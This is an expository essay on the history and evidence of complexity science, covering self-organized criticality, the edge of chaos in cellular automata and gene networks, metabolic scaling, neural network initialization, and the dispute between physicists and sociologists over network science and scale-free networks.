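The sandpile model was probably most useful to researchers who study plasmas, which are gases so hot that their atoms have lost electrons. The energies of solar flares follow a power law over more than eight orders of magnitude. Astronomers had noticed this before 1987 but had no general explanation for it. In 1991 Edward Lu and Russell Hamilton adapted the sandpile model to flares, with magnetic energy in place of sand. Their model implies that flares occur at random times. One set of X-ray observations supported this in 1998, but another contradicted it a year later. Fusion researchers used sandpile models to study sudden losses of energy from reactors, including features unrelated to power laws.

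Over time, these researchers adopted a weaker claim than Bak's. They now often speak of "multiscale avalanching", meaning that a slowly driven system releases energy in bursts of many sizes, whether or not it is at a critical point. This still gives them a reason to study flares of all sizes together instead of explaining each one separately.

Rain may be a case of partial self-tuning. In 2006 Ole Peters and David Neelin found that rainfall increases abruptly once the air holds more than a certain amount of water vapour, and that it varies most near that threshold. Evaporation adds vapour and rain removes it, which keeps the atmosphere near the threshold much of the time. But the amount of vapour varies over a range and never settles at the exact critical value. Brain scans have suggested that brain activity also stays near a critical point without settling on it.

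Watkins and colleagues conclude that self-organized criticality is real but "almost certainly not ubiquitous". They suggest that it requires threshold-like interactions, avalanches, and a driving force much slower than the avalanches. They also want to see correlations across space and time, because a power law in event sizes can arise without them. Few field studies have data good enough for this. They accept that, outside computer models, even the core claim still lacked unquestioned evidence, although they count earthquakes, flares and rain as possible examples.

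The reviewers defend the idea partly by arguing that it was useful even where it was wrong. It had attracted more than 6,600 citations and brought together specialists in heavy tails, fractals and 1/f noise who had barely known of one another's work. The reviewers had spent much of their careers on the subject, so they are hardly neutral, but the history of plasma physics supports them.

The idea has had less success in economics. The collection *Self-Organized Criticality, Three Decades Later* includes a paper on economic fluctuations, but Bouchaud calls it "debatable" whether markets are literally self-organized critical systems. He uses the idea as a metaphor for the possibility that competition makes markets efficient from day to day but fragile as a whole. Experiments with rice or sand cannot test that version, and economists would need a more specific model to do so.

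## The edge of chaos and the search for general laws of complexity

Bak's sandpile reaches a critical state because grains keep arriving slowly. Other researchers connected with the Santa Fe Institute argued that evolution should push living things towards a critical state on the border between order and chaos, because systems process information best there. This idea, called the edge of chaos, was one of the leading candidates for a general law of complexity.

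### Cellular automata and lambda

Much of the early evidence came from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At every step, all the cells look at their neighbours and change state according to the same rule. For a row of cells that can be 0 or 1, with one neighbour on each side, a rule is a list of eight entries. In this example, each cell adopts the majority state of its neighbourhood:

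| Neighbourhood | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New state of the middle cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The computer scientist Christopher Langton wanted a single number that would predict how a rule behaves. He chose one state as "quiescent", or inactive, and defined λ (lambda) as the share of entries in the rule's table that lead to any other state. If 0 is quiescent, the majority rule has λ = 4/8 = 0.5.

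Langton sampled many rules on two-dimensional grids. When λ was close to 0, the pattern usually froze quickly. As λ rose, typical rules first produced short repeating cycles, then long-lived, complicated patterns, and finally apparent randomness. In *Computation at the Edge of Chaos* (1990), Langton argued that computation requires a system to store, transmit and modify information. A frozen pattern can store information but not transmit it, and a chaotic one scrambles it. He therefore expected rules capable of complex computation to lie near the critical values of λ, where order changes to chaos.

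But λ describes only how rules behave on average. Rules with the same intermediate λ can behave very differently, and Langton's averages changed gradually, without the sharp jump expected at a phase transition. He also had no independent measure of how well a rule computes.

### Packard's experiment

The physicist Norman Packard supplied such a measure in 1988 by evolving rules to perform a task. The cells form a ring, and each updates based on its own state and those of the three neighbours on either side. If more than half of the cells start as 1, every cell should end as 1, and otherwise every cell should end as 0.

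This is hard because each cell's update depends on only part of the ring. The simple majority rule in the table fails because any two adjacent cells in the same state keep each other in that state forever. The ring freezes into blocks, so information never reaches distant cells.

With seven cells in a neighbourhood, a rule has 2^7 = 128 entries, so there are 2^128 possible rules. Packard searched them with a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection. It scored a population of rules on the task, discarded the worst, and replaced them by combining and randomly altering the others. The first generation was spread evenly over all values of λ, but after 100 generations the rules had gathered around λ = 0.24 and λ = 0.83, close to the two regions where Packard had located the transition to chaos. There are two such regions because swapping 0s and 1s turns a rule with a low λ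 into an equivalent one with a high λ. Packard concluded that evolution favours rules near the edge of chaos when it selects for complex computation.

### The failed replication

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993), in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, gave a simple reason to doubt this result. The task treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should have λ close to 0.5. A rule with a lower λ has more entries that lead to 0 than to 1, so it will reduce the number of 1s on some rings that have slightly more 1s than 0s. For example, a ring of 149 cells might go from 75 1s to 74. If the rule classifies rings with 74 1s correctly, it will then turn every cell to 0, which is the wrong answer for the original ring. The further λ is from 0.5, the more rings cause such errors.

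A rule that the mathematicians Gács, Kurdyumov and Levin had already designed for research on reliable computation supported the argument. A cell in state 0 takes the majority state among itself and the cells one and three places to its left, and a cell in state 1 does the same with the cells to its right. The rule has a λ of exactly 0.5 and classified about 98% of test rings correctly. By Packard's measure, 0.5 is in the middle of the chaotic region, but the rule does not behave chaotically.

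Mitchell and colleagues then repeated the experiment. They could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so they chose reasonable values and checked that small changes did not matter:

1. Start with 100 random rules, spread evenly over λ.
2. Run each rule on 300 random rings of 149 cells, half with a majority of 1s and half with a majority of 0s. Score it by the share of cells that end in the correct state.
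3. Keep the best 50 rules. Create 50 new ones by combining pairs of old rules and flipping about four entries in each.
4. Repeat for 100 generations.

In 30 runs, no rules survived near Packard's critical values. The surviving rules clustered around 0.43 in 14 runs and around 0.57 in the other 16. The best scored about 0.95, compared with 0.98 for the designed rule, and continuing 16 of the runs to 300 generations brought no improvement.

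Much of the movement towards a λ of 0.5 happened because most rules have values near it, and had nothing to do with computation. About 95% of all possible rules have a λ between 0.41 and 0.59, for the same reason that 128 coin tosses usually give about 64 heads. When Mitchell and colleagues turned off selection and let the rules change at random, the population still drifted to around 0.5 within about ten generations.

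The rules ended up slightly to one side of λ = 0.5 because selection favored a shortcut. A rule with a λ of 0.43 turns most cells to 0 unless there is a large block of 1s, which it expands to fill the ring. Such a block is a fairly good sign that 1s are in the majority, and the low λ makes the rule less likely to create one by accident. Rules near 0.57 do the same with 0s and 1s swapped. Once a population had adopted one of these shortcuts, it never found the better, balanced solution.

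The replication did not explain Packard's result. He had penalised rules that were too similar to one another, but adding a comparable penalty to the replication made little difference. He also did not report the scores of the rules at his two peaks, so those rules may not have been good at the task.

The test does not refute the edge of chaos in general, because the task determines the best λ and so it could never have fairly tested whether computation favours the transition to chaos. Supporters could also give up λ and keep the idea. *Computational capabilities at the edge of chaos for one dimensional system* (2019) modified some automata so that their rules could vary continuously, and found more information processing near the transition to chaos, but not where λ would place it. It measured structure in the patterns rather than success at any task, so it supports a narrower claim. Mitchell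 complained in 1995 that the edge of chaos was "a moving target" because its proponents kept changing the definition.

### Kauffman's networks of genes

The biologist Stuart Kauffman had reached a similar idea by studying genes. Every cell in an animal has essentially the same genes, yet a liver cell and a nerve cell are very different. In 1969 Kauffman modelled the genes as a network of N switches. Each gene is on or off, and a fixed rule determines its next state from the states of K other genes. Biologists knew almost nothing about real gene circuits, so he chose the connections and rules at random.

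A network of N genes, each either on or off, has 2^N possible states, so it must eventually return to an earlier state. From then on it repeats the same cycle, called an attractor. Kauffman proposed that each type of cell is an attractor. In the smallest example, two genes each switch the other off. The network can settle with the first on and the second off, or the reverse, so the same genes support two stable types of cell.

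Whether a random network is orderly or chaotic depends on how a small disturbance spreads. If someone flips one gene, on average K other genes take it as an input. If each rule gives "on" with probability p, a gene that receives a changed input changes its own state with probability 2p(1 − p). The average number of genes that differ one step later is therefore

s = 2p(1 − p) · K

The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived this condition in 1986. If p is 0.5, s is K/2. With one input per gene, disturbances die out, and with four, they double at every step until they spread through much of the network. At K = 2, s is 1 and the network is critical, like a brain in which each active site activates one other.

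Kauffman argued that evolution keeps gene networks near the edge of chaos, where a cell is stable enough to survive disturbances but can still respond to signals. Shalizi's notebook page *The Edge of Chaos* describes two versions of this claim. In one, natural selection favours the edge, and in the other, systems have an inherent drive towards it. Kauffman himself often emphasised order that selection did not have to create.

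Fifty years later, Bornholdt and Kauffman (2019), in *Ensembles, Dynamics, and Cell Types*, judged the idea a success and considered it established that cell types are attractors. In one experiment, biologists used either of two chemicals to turn immature blood cells into a type of white blood cell. Gene activity first diverged between the two treatments and then converged on the same pattern, as it should if that pattern is an attractor. This is good evidence for attractors, but ordered networks have attractors too, so it does little to show whether gene networks are critical.

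They also revisited Kauffman's prediction that the number of cell types grows as a power of the amount of DNA per cell. They call the theoretical exponent of 0.63 comparable to the 0.88 found in the data. But if one organism has 1,000 times as much DNA as another, the theory predicts about 80 times as many cell types, while the data imply about 440 times as many. The theoretical exponent is also uncertain, because in 2003 Björn Samuelsson and Carl Troein proved that the number of attractors in critical random networks grows faster than any power of N. A power law can therefore hold only if one excludes many attractors, such as those that small timing errors would destroy.

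### Evidence from real gene networks

Biologists have since built many Boolean models of real cell processes, using experiments to determine which genes affect which. The average s in these models is close to 1, and *Effective connectivity determines the critical dynamics of biochemical networks* (2021) describes the criticality of such networks as widely accepted.

Park, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Models of Cell Processes are Far from the Edge of Chaos*, found a problem with this evidence. Most of the models include source nodes, which represent conditions outside the model, such as the presence of a hormone. A source node keeps its value, so if a researcher flips it, it stays flipped and the disturbance never dies out. Suppose a model has 15 ordinary genes with an average s of 0.8 and five source nodes with an average of 1.6. The overall average is 1, although disturbances within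 the network die out.

Only nine of the 72 models that Park and colleagues examined had no source nodes, whereas more than 75% of comparable random networks have none. When they held the source nodes fixed, the typical s fell below 1. In a model of gut bacteria, s fell from about 1 to 0.39. They also followed disturbances for thousands of steps, because the effect after one step does not reliably predict the long-run effect in a small, non-random network. Most disturbances were temporary, and even lasting ones often had little effect on the cell's overall behaviour. Exceptions included a model of the cell cycle in the plant *Arabidopsis*, which had an s above 1.2.

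Researchers still disagree about whether gene networks operate close to the edge of chaos. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024), which covers 122 models, reported strong evidence that they do. But Claus Kadelka, the mathematician who led that analysis, accepts in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (2026) that handling source nodes properly moves most models towards the ordered side. He also warns that researchers may prefer to publish models with interesting properties such as criticality, and that some assume particular kinds of rules when data are missing.

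Another argument for criticality weakened later in 2026. In real gene networks, one input can often settle a gene's state whatever the others do. Theorists had found that random networks built only from a strict version of this kind of rule have an average s of exactly 1, for any number of inputs, which suggested that cells might be critical with almost no tuning. Ghosh and Kadelka (2026), in *Uniform sampling of canalizing Boolean functions reveals hidden biases*, showed that this value depends on how one picks the rules. The usual software chooses at random among recipes for building a rule, and insensitive rules have more recipes, so it picks them more often. If every distinct rule is equally likely, s rises with the number of inputs, towards about 1.18. Real networks therefore favour insensitive rules even more strongly than biologists had thought.

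Current evidence suggests that the individual cell processes biologists have modelled are ordered rather than critical. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a whole cell might still be critical because of how these processes interact, but nobody has a tested model of a whole cell's gene network that could settle the question.

### One theory for cells, economies and minds

Kauffman and others at Santa Fe wanted a theory that covered much more than genes. In a lecture in the early 1990s, John Holland listed trade balances, AIDS, mental health and computer viruses among the problems that arise in "complex adaptive systems". He expected general principles to govern all such systems and to help solve their problems. Kauffman thought the bacterium *E. coli* and the company IBM were both poised on the edge of chaos, and wrote in *The Sciences of Complexity and Origins of Order* that they "know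 their respective worlds in the same way".

In *From Complexity to Perplexity*, an article for *Scientific American*, the journalist John Horgan (1995) accused the institute of promising far more than it had delivered. He noted that researchers could not agree on what complexity was. The physicist Seth Lloyd had counted at least 31 definitions. One measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, which makes random typing more complex than a novel.

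Horgan also thought the whole field rested on a bad inference. Simple rules can generate complicated patterns on a computer, so researchers concluded that simple rules must underlie many of the complicated patterns in the world. This is the same mistake as inferring self-organized criticality from a power law. But Horgan went too far when he said that a 1994 paper by the philosopher Naomi Oreskes and colleagues had refuted this reasoning. They argued that nobody can prove a model of a natural system true, because our knowledge of such systems is always incomplete. That applies equally to weather models, which are still useful because people can check their forecasts.

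Horgan compared complexity with earlier attempts at a unified theory, including cybernetics and catastrophe theory. Cybernetics, which Norbert Wiener launched in the 1940s, sought common principles of feedback and control in animals and machines. Catastrophe theory, which the mathematician René Thom developed in the 1960s, classifies the ways a smooth change in conditions can cause a sudden jump. In the 1970s enthusiasts applied it to frightened dogs, prison riots and stock market crashes, often with little data. Both produced useful mathematics or engineering, but neither became the general science its supporters had hoped for. According to RealKM's *Can engineers and scientists ever master "complexity"?*, Horgan later described this history as a cycle of boom and bust.

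Many of the harshest critics he cited belonged to the institute. Jack Cowan, one of its founders, complained of "tremendous hype" and of researchers who took a simulation seriously as soon as it reminded them of something in nature. Anderson, a board member, doubted that principles that work at one level, such as atoms, will also work at others, such as cells or societies. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who had visited twice, called the study of artificial life on computers "basically a fact-free science". The institute had also helped pay for the replication of Packard's experiment, and two of the three researchers who did it worked there.

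### How Santa Fe researchers replied

Brian Arthur told Horgan that "ninety percent" of the exaggeration came from journalists. That is hard to accept, because Kauffman himself compared *E. coli* with IBM. In the same article, Bak predicted that economics, psychology and evolutionary biology would become hard sciences "in the next years".

Kauffman partly agreed with Maynard Smith, his former teacher. He said that artificial life sometimes drifts into "really neat computer games", but that he almost always built his own simulations to work out how something in the world operates. His work on genes supports this claim, since it led to predictions that biologists could test. He also suggested that a "new fundamental force" opposes the universe's drift towards disorder, but this idea led to no testable predictions. Gell-Mann saw no need for one, because the known laws of physics already allow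 order to increase in places that receive energy from outside, such as the Earth.

Others gave up on a unified theory of complex systems. Mitchell said she did not know what such a theory would even mean. Farmer was more hopeful, but wrote in *The Second Law of Organization* that researchers were still waiting for major breakthroughs towards any broad theory. Horgan thought that without a unified theory, the institute would be just another place where people use computers to study problems in their own fields. This undervalues the institute, because bringing those people together can be worthwhile even if no single theory covers all their subjects. Its work on metabolism is a good example.

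### Metabolic scaling

Large animals use less energy per kilogram than small ones. In 1932 the biologist Max Kleiber found that an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4. An elephant with 100,000 times the mass of a mouse therefore uses about 5,600 times as much energy. Biologists had expected an exponent of 2/3, because an animal loses heat through its surface. With that exponent, the elephant would use about 2,200 times as much energy as the mouse.

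In 1997 the physicist Geoffrey West and the ecologists James Brown and Brian Enquist, who had come together through the Santa Fe Institute, explained the 3/4 by the way blood vessels branch. They assumed that the vessels reach every part of the body, that the smallest ones are the same size in all animals, and that evolution has minimised the energy needed to pump blood. In outline:

1. Suppose one animal has eight times as many capillaries as another. It uses eight times as much energy, because each capillary supplies the same amount.
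2. The capillaries fill eight times the volume, so the longest vessels must be twice as long.
3. In the large vessels, the total cross-section stays the same at each branching, so it is eight times as large as in the smaller animal. The volume of blood is therefore 8 × 2 = 16 times as large.
4. Blood makes up a constant share of body mass, so the animal is 16 times as heavy. It uses 16^(3/4) = 8 times as much energy.

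The institute had promised findings like this, in which a simple mechanism explains a pattern across very different species. Ecologists used this result to build a broader theory of how body size and temperature affect growth, lifespan and populations.

The 3/4-power scaling of metabolic rate with body mass is less well supported as a universal law. In 2001 Peter Dodds, Daniel Rothman and Joshua Weitz found that the data did not rule out an exponent of 2/3 and that the derivation of 3/4 had gaps. In 2010 Tom Kolokotrones and colleagues showed that the relationship for mammals curves on logarithmic axes, so no single exponent fits all sizes. Other groups of organisms have different exponents. Ecologists still use 3/4 as a rough rule, but they disagree about its cause.

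### Order and chaos in neural networks

The border between order and chaos also matters in artificial neural networks, the technology behind most modern AI. A deep network passes its input through many layers. Before training, engineers give its connections random strengths, and they have to decide how large these should typically be.

The calculation resembles Derrida and Pomeau's for genes. Suppose each unit has n inputs and each connection strength has variance c/n. In a common type of layer, which replaces negative values with zero, the squared difference between two almost identical inputs changes by a factor of c/2 on average. After 50 layers, it shrinks to about 0.5% of its original size if c is 1.8 and grows about 117-fold if c is 2.2. The signals that train the network travel backwards through the layers and shrink or grow in the same way, so learning stalls or becomes unstable.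 Both problems disappear at c = 2.

Kaiming He and colleagues recommended this value in 2015 simply to keep signals the same size from layer to layer. Over the next two years, researchers at Google and Stanford, including Ben Poole, Samuel Schoenholz and Surya Ganguli, developed a general theory of the transition between order and chaos in such networks. They showed that networks that start closer to this transition can be trained at greater depth. In 2018 a related group used the theory to train a 10,000-layer network without any of the usual aids to stability.

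Engineers still choose the size of the initial connections carefully, but they rarely need to start exactly at the transition, because most large networks now have shortcuts around layers and steps that rescale the signals. These make training much less sensitive to the starting values. The theory draws more on physicists' work on disordered magnets and random neural networks in the 1980s than on Langton's automata. It concerns how to start training, so it does not imply that a trained network, or a brain, should end up at the edge of chaos.

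## Physicists' network science and sociologists' network analysis

In the late 1990s physicists reported that networks of film actors, power stations, web pages and molecules in living cells have much the same structure. Sociologists had been studying networks of people since the 1930s and had their own mathematical tools. Many of them resented the physicists, who often did not know this work, but the two groups later shared methods, journals and some researchers.

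### What sociologists had by 1998

A network consists of nodes, such as people, and links between them, such as friendships. The psychiatrist Jacob Moreno drew diagrams of social networks, called sociograms, in the 1930s. When 14 girls ran away from a reformatory in Hudson, New York, within two weeks, Moreno mapped the relationships there and argued that the runaways' positions in the network mattered more than their personalities.

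Researchers then looked for ways to measure how central a person is. In *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street*, the sociologist Linton Freeman (2008) traces the idea to experiments at MIT in the late 1940s, in which Alex Bavelas and his students varied who could communicate with whom. In 1979 Freeman reduced a confusing set of proposed measures to three. Degree is a person's number of links. Closeness is higher when a person can reach everyone else in fewer steps. Betweenness counts the shortest paths between other people that pass through the person. If five people pass messages along a line, A–B–C–D–E, then B and C both have a degree of two, but C has the higher betweenness because it lies between four pairs of people, while B lies between only three. Phillip Bonacich added a measure in which a link to a central person counts for more than a link to a peripheral one.

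Another line of research concerned how many steps separate strangers. In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram asked volunteers to get a letter to a stockbroker near Boston by passing it only to people they knew personally. In the version that Milgram published with Jeffrey Travers in 1969, 64 of 296 letters arrived, through about five intermediaries on average. Long chains are more likely to break, so the true average was probably higher.

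The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and the mathematician Manfred Kochen had already worked out why such chains could be short. If each of 200 million Americans knew 1,000 others at random, two strangers would have only about a 0.5% chance of sharing an acquaintance, but a 99% chance of being connected by some chain of two intermediaries. In reality a person's acquaintances tend to know one another, so each step reaches fewer new people. Pool and Kochen could not fully work out how much this lengthens the chains. They wrote their paper in the late 1950s but published it only in 1978, in the first issue of the journal *Social Networks*.

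Sociologists also had a way to simplify large networks. In 1976 Harrison White, Scott Boorman and Ronald Breiger grouped people into "blocks" if they had similar ties to everyone else, whether or not they had ties to each other. In 1983 Paul Holland, Kathryn Laskey and Samuel Leinhardt turned this into a statistical model, the stochastic block model, in which the probability of a tie between two people depends only on their blocks. For example, three probabilities could describe friendships in two school classes: 20% within one class, 25% within the other, and 2% between them. A researcher can then test whether a proposed division fits the data instead of judging by eye.

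By the 1990s social network analysis had a professional society, an annual conference called Sunbelt, its own journal and standard software. Freeman counts White and Derek de Solla Price, who studied citations, among the several physicists who had read the field's literature and joined it.

### Small worlds

In 1998 Duncan Watts, whom Freeman describes as a physicist-engineer, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz solved much of Pool and Kochen's problem with a simple model in *Nature*:

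1. Arrange n nodes in a ring and link each one to its k nearest neighbours.
2. Go through the links one by one. With probability p, move one end of the link to a random node.
3. Measure the average number of steps between two nodes, and the clustering, which is the share of a node's neighbours that have links to each other.

With 1,000 nodes and ten links each, the original ring has an average path of about 50 steps and clustering of 0.67. Moving every link reduces the average path to about three steps, but clustering drops to 0.01. Moving just one link in 100, however, cuts the average path by more than two-thirds and clustering by only about 3%. A shortcut shortens paths for all the nodes near either end, but moving a link breaks up few groups of mutual neighbours. People can therefore have close-knit circles of friends and still be a few steps from everyone else.

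Watts and Strogatz found the same combination in three real networks. The table compares each with a random network that has the same number of nodes and links.

| Network | Average path | Average path if random | Clustering | Clustering if random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film actors who have appeared together | 3.65 | 2.99 | 0.79 | 0.00027 |
| Power grid of the western United States | 18.7 | 12.4 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
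| Nerve cells of a small worm | 2.65 | 2.25 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

As Watts told The New York Times, actors choose their films and engineers build power lines in completely different ways, so it was not obvious why their networks should look alike. The model offers a modest explanation, since almost any clustered network with a few random shortcuts will show the same resemblance.

### Preferential attachment

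In 1999 the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert drew attention to a different feature, the uneven distribution of links. In a random network, nearly every node has close to the average number of links, but on the web a few pages have enormous numbers of them. The probability that a page has k incoming links falls roughly as 1/k², according to Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018). Barabási and Albert called networks with this kind of power law "scale-free".

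They explained the pattern with growth and preferential attachment. At each step a new node arrives and makes m links to existing nodes, which attract links in proportion to the number they already have. After t steps there are about mt links with 2mt ends. A node with k links holds k of those ends, so each new link goes to it with probability k/(2mt). Since m links arrive at each step, the node grows at the rate

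dk/dt = m · k/(2mt) = k/(2t)

A node that arrived at step s with m links therefore has

k = m · √(t/s)

links at step t. For example, if m is 3, then after 10,000 steps a node from step 100 has about 30 links and a node from step 2,500 has six. A node has more than k links only if it arrived before step t · m²/k², and because nodes arrive at a steady rate, the share that did is m²/k². The tail exponent is thus 2, and the exponent for having exactly k links, which network scientists usually quote, is 3:

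P(k) = 2m²/k³, which is proportional to k^(−3)

Simon's 1955 growth model has the same mechanism as Barabási and Albert's network model. Its tail exponent, as with firm sizes, is 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of growth that goes to newcomers. In Barabási and Albert's model, each link connects a new node to an existing one, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links it already has. Half of the link ends go to new nodes, so a is 1/2 and the tail exponent is 2.

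Price had even applied the mechanism to a network. In 1976 he proposed that papers gain citations in proportion to the number they already have, plus one so that uncited papers have a chance. If each paper cites m others, a paper with q citations grows at the rate

dq/dt = m · (q + 1) / [(m + 1) · t]

and the same argument gives a tail exponent of 1 + 1/m. With ten references per paper, P(q) falls roughly as q^(−2.1) for highly cited papers. This is closer to the figure for the web than Barabási and Albert's own exponent of 3, because Price's model distinguishes links a page receives from links it makes.

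Hidalgo (2018), in *Disconnected fragmented or united*, traces the idea back further, to John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922. He lists Simon, the sociologist Robert Merton, Price, and Barabási and Albert as rediscoverers, though he notes that Simon cited Yule.

Barabási and Albert's main addition was the claim that one mechanism shaped networks of many kinds. This led other physicists to ask what highly unequal numbers of links would do to anything that spreads over a network. In a standard model of an epidemic, an infection can persist only if its strength (the rate of transmission along a link divided by the rate of recovery) exceeds

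(average of k) / (average of k²)

If everyone has ten contacts, this threshold is 0.1. If 1% of people have 500 contacts and the rest have five, the average is still about ten, but the threshold falls to 0.004. In an infinitely large network with a tail exponent below 2, the average of k² is infinite and there is no threshold. Romualdo Pastor-Satorras and Alessandro Vespignani published this result in 2001, and neither Simon nor Price anticipated it. Physicists also found that such networks survive the loss of random nodes but break into disconnected pieces if someone removes the best-connected ones.

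The mechanism itself fits less well. The derivation implies that the oldest nodes should have the most links, but *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) notes that the most popular websites are not necessarily the oldest. Newman's 2003 review, *The structure and function of complex networks*, notes that the web as a whole follows a power law, but the distribution within particular domains has a single peak. Barabási and Albert's defenders reply that the model is meant to explain only one feature, and that a specific network needs additional ingredients. That is reasonable for a physicist who wants to know what many networks have in common, but sociologists usually want to know why particular people form ties, which a single universal rule does little to explain.

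### The sociologists' response

The best-known phrase from this reaction is the title of Bonacich's 2004 article "The Invasion of the Physicists", a short review in *Social Networks* of popular books by Watts and Barabási. Bonacich acknowledged that the two had caused some resentment. Freeman published a history of the field the same year, partly to answer the fashionable notion that social network research was a "new science", according to *A collection of tributes to Linton C. Freeman*.

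Freeman's history included a map of who cited whom in research on small worlds. Between 1998 and 2003, physicists published more on the subject than social network researchers had in 45 years, and the two groups rarely cited each other. Freeman complained that Watts and Strogatz had borrowed only the phrase "small world". They had cited Milgram, but not Pool and Kochen or a model that White had published in 1970. Barabási, Albert and Hawoong Jeong did not mention Price in a 1999 paper on the distribution of links.

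Others found the publicity more irritating than the citations. In *Isolated social networkers*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Hargittai (2005) pointed out that a new physics paper on the Eurovision Song Contest had findings similar to those the blog had reported more than a year earlier.

Some physicists did know the older work. Newman opened *Who is the best connected scientist* by acknowledging at least half a century of social network analysis, then argued that physicists could contribute because the techniques of statistical physics are well suited to large networks. His data covered more than a million scientific authors, whereas sociologists had mostly studied groups small enough to interview.

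Analyzing networks of that size required faster algorithms. In 1999 Watts wrote in the *American Journal of Sociology* that betweenness would probably take too much computation to be practical. Two years later Newman and the computer scientist Ulrik Brandes independently published a much faster method. The older method's running time is proportional to the cube of the number of nodes, and the new one's to the number of nodes times the number of links. For a million people with ten million links, the new method takes 100,000 times less work.

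Newman had found betweenness in a sociology textbook and cited Freeman for it. In 2002 he and Michelle Girvan used a version of it for links to find communities:

1. Calculate how many shortest paths run along each link.
2. Remove the link with the most, since links between communities carry the most traffic.
3. Recalculate and repeat until the network falls apart into groups.

They tested this on a university karate club that the anthropologist Wayne Zachary had observed in the 1970s. The club had 34 members and split in two after a dispute. The physicists' method was based on a measure from sociology. Using only the friendships from before the split, it put all but one member on the correct side.

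In 2002 molecular biophysicists found that betweenness could identify the few parts of a protein that are critical to its folding. By 2008 physicists and biologists cited Freeman's original paper on betweenness far more often than social scientists did. Freeman concluded that his colleagues should stop treating the physicists as interlopers and build on their work. His argument was credible because he had helped document the neglect, though he also had a reason to welcome citations to his own paper.

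### How common are scale-free networks?

Some network scientists disputed the claim that most networks are scale-free. In 2003 James Holland Jones and Mark Handcock ran statistical tests on data about sexual contacts and disputed that they followed a power law. *Scale-free networks are rare* (Broido and Clauset, 2019) reports a much larger test, on 928 data sets from biology, technology, society and other areas, using the power-law procedure that Clauset had developed with Shalizi and Newman.

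A data set can contain several distributions. On the web, one can count the links a page receives, the links it makes, or both. Broido and Clauset therefore tested each distribution and sorted the data sets by how strong the evidence was. The categories overlap, so the percentages do not add up to 100.

| Category | Main requirement | All networks | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | Nearly every version passes all the tests below | 4% | 0% |
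| Strong | Also no better alternative, and an exponent for P(k) between 2 and 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Weak | Also at least 50 nodes in the power-law range | 19% | 31% |
| Weakest | A power law is plausible for at least half the versions | 29% | 48% |
| Super-weak | No alternative fits better, even if the power law fits badly | 46% | 41% |
| Not scale-free | Neither "weakest" nor "super-weak" | 49% | 50% |

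A lognormal distribution fitted at least as well as a power law in 88% of the data sets. The data sets were not a representative sample, since 28% were fungus and slime mould networks, none of them scale-free. But leaving these out raised the share in the strongest category only from 4% to 5%.

Barabási's *Love is all you need* answered a preprint of the study in March 2018. He argued that theorists had known since 2001 that real networks deviate from a pure power law, because nodes disappear, age or differ in their appeal. He compared expecting a pure power law to expecting a feather to fall as it would in a vacuum. He also found that Broido and Clauset's test put no network made by preferential attachment in the strongest category, but classed about half of purely random networks as at least weakly scale-free.

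The second criticism exposed a real problem with the categories. The artificial networks had directed links, and preferential attachment gives a power law only for links received, so they were unlikely to pass a test that required nearly every version of a network to qualify. In the published paper, Broido and Clauset also tried a rule under which one qualifying version was enough. The artificial networks then passed, but only 18% of real data sets reached the top category. If half of random networks qualify as weakly scale-free, the test is too lenient in its lower categories, which makes the claim that scale-free networks are universal look weaker.

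Barabási's argument about corrections also makes the theory harder to test from degrees alone. He lists cutoffs, stretched exponentials and logarithmic corrections among the shapes the theory allows, so it can fit almost any set of degrees and needs other evidence. He suggests that researchers who know when each link formed can check directly whether nodes with more links attract new ones faster.

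Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, made the looser definition precise. They required a power law only in the limit of ever larger numbers of links, and allowed any shape below that. By this standard, 49% of the undirected networks they examined had a power law. But they also proved that, with a definition this general, no test on a finite network can establish whether it holds. They had to rely on whether several estimates of the exponent agreed, and they admitted that their threshold for calling something a power law was arbitrary.

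Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019), in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*, borrowed a test from the physics of critical points. They took random samples of a quarter, half and three-quarters of each network's nodes. If a power law bends only because the network is finite, the bend should shift predictably with sample size, so that all the curves coincide after rescaling. Many of the about 200 networks passed, including networks of protein interactions and of links between web pages. Transport and social networks often did not.

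Researchers on both sides therefore found that strict power laws often don't fit social networks, the kind that sociologists study. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, attributes much of the remaining dispute to some researchers using "network" to mean an ideal object that grows forever, while others mean the finite data they have. He thinks it matters far more whether a distribution has a heavy tail than whether it is exactly a power law. He is right for most practical purposes, including epidemics in finite populations, where the average of k² is always finite.

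The measurements are still sensitive to choices made in fitting. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, reanalysed 3,440 sets of degrees from the collection that Broido and Clauset used. Many nodes often have exactly the number of links at which the power law supposedly begins. In 9.9% of the fits, keeping more or fewer of those nodes moved the tail exponent across 2, the boundary between finite and infinite variance. In one co-authorship network of physicists, the exponent was 3.0 or 6.0 depending on the range of starting points the computer searched. Some researchers continue as before. *Emergent scale-free networks* calls scale-free structure a "hallmark feature" of many complex networks, and *Scale-freeness under node removal* (2026) still uses the test based on rescaling.

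### How the two fields came together

Watts did more than anyone else to bring the physicists' work into sociology. He published in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1999, the year after the *Nature* paper, and joined the sociology department at Columbia University. Watts (2004), *The "New" Science of Networks*, with "new" in quotation marks, reviewed the subject for sociologists.

Watts also began to collect data on people. In 2003 he, Peter Dodds and Roby Muhamad repeated Milgram's experiment by e-mail, with more than 60,000 participants and 18 targets in 13 countries. Only 384 of about 24,000 chains reached their targets. After correcting for the chains that broke off, they estimated that a typical chain would take five to seven steps.

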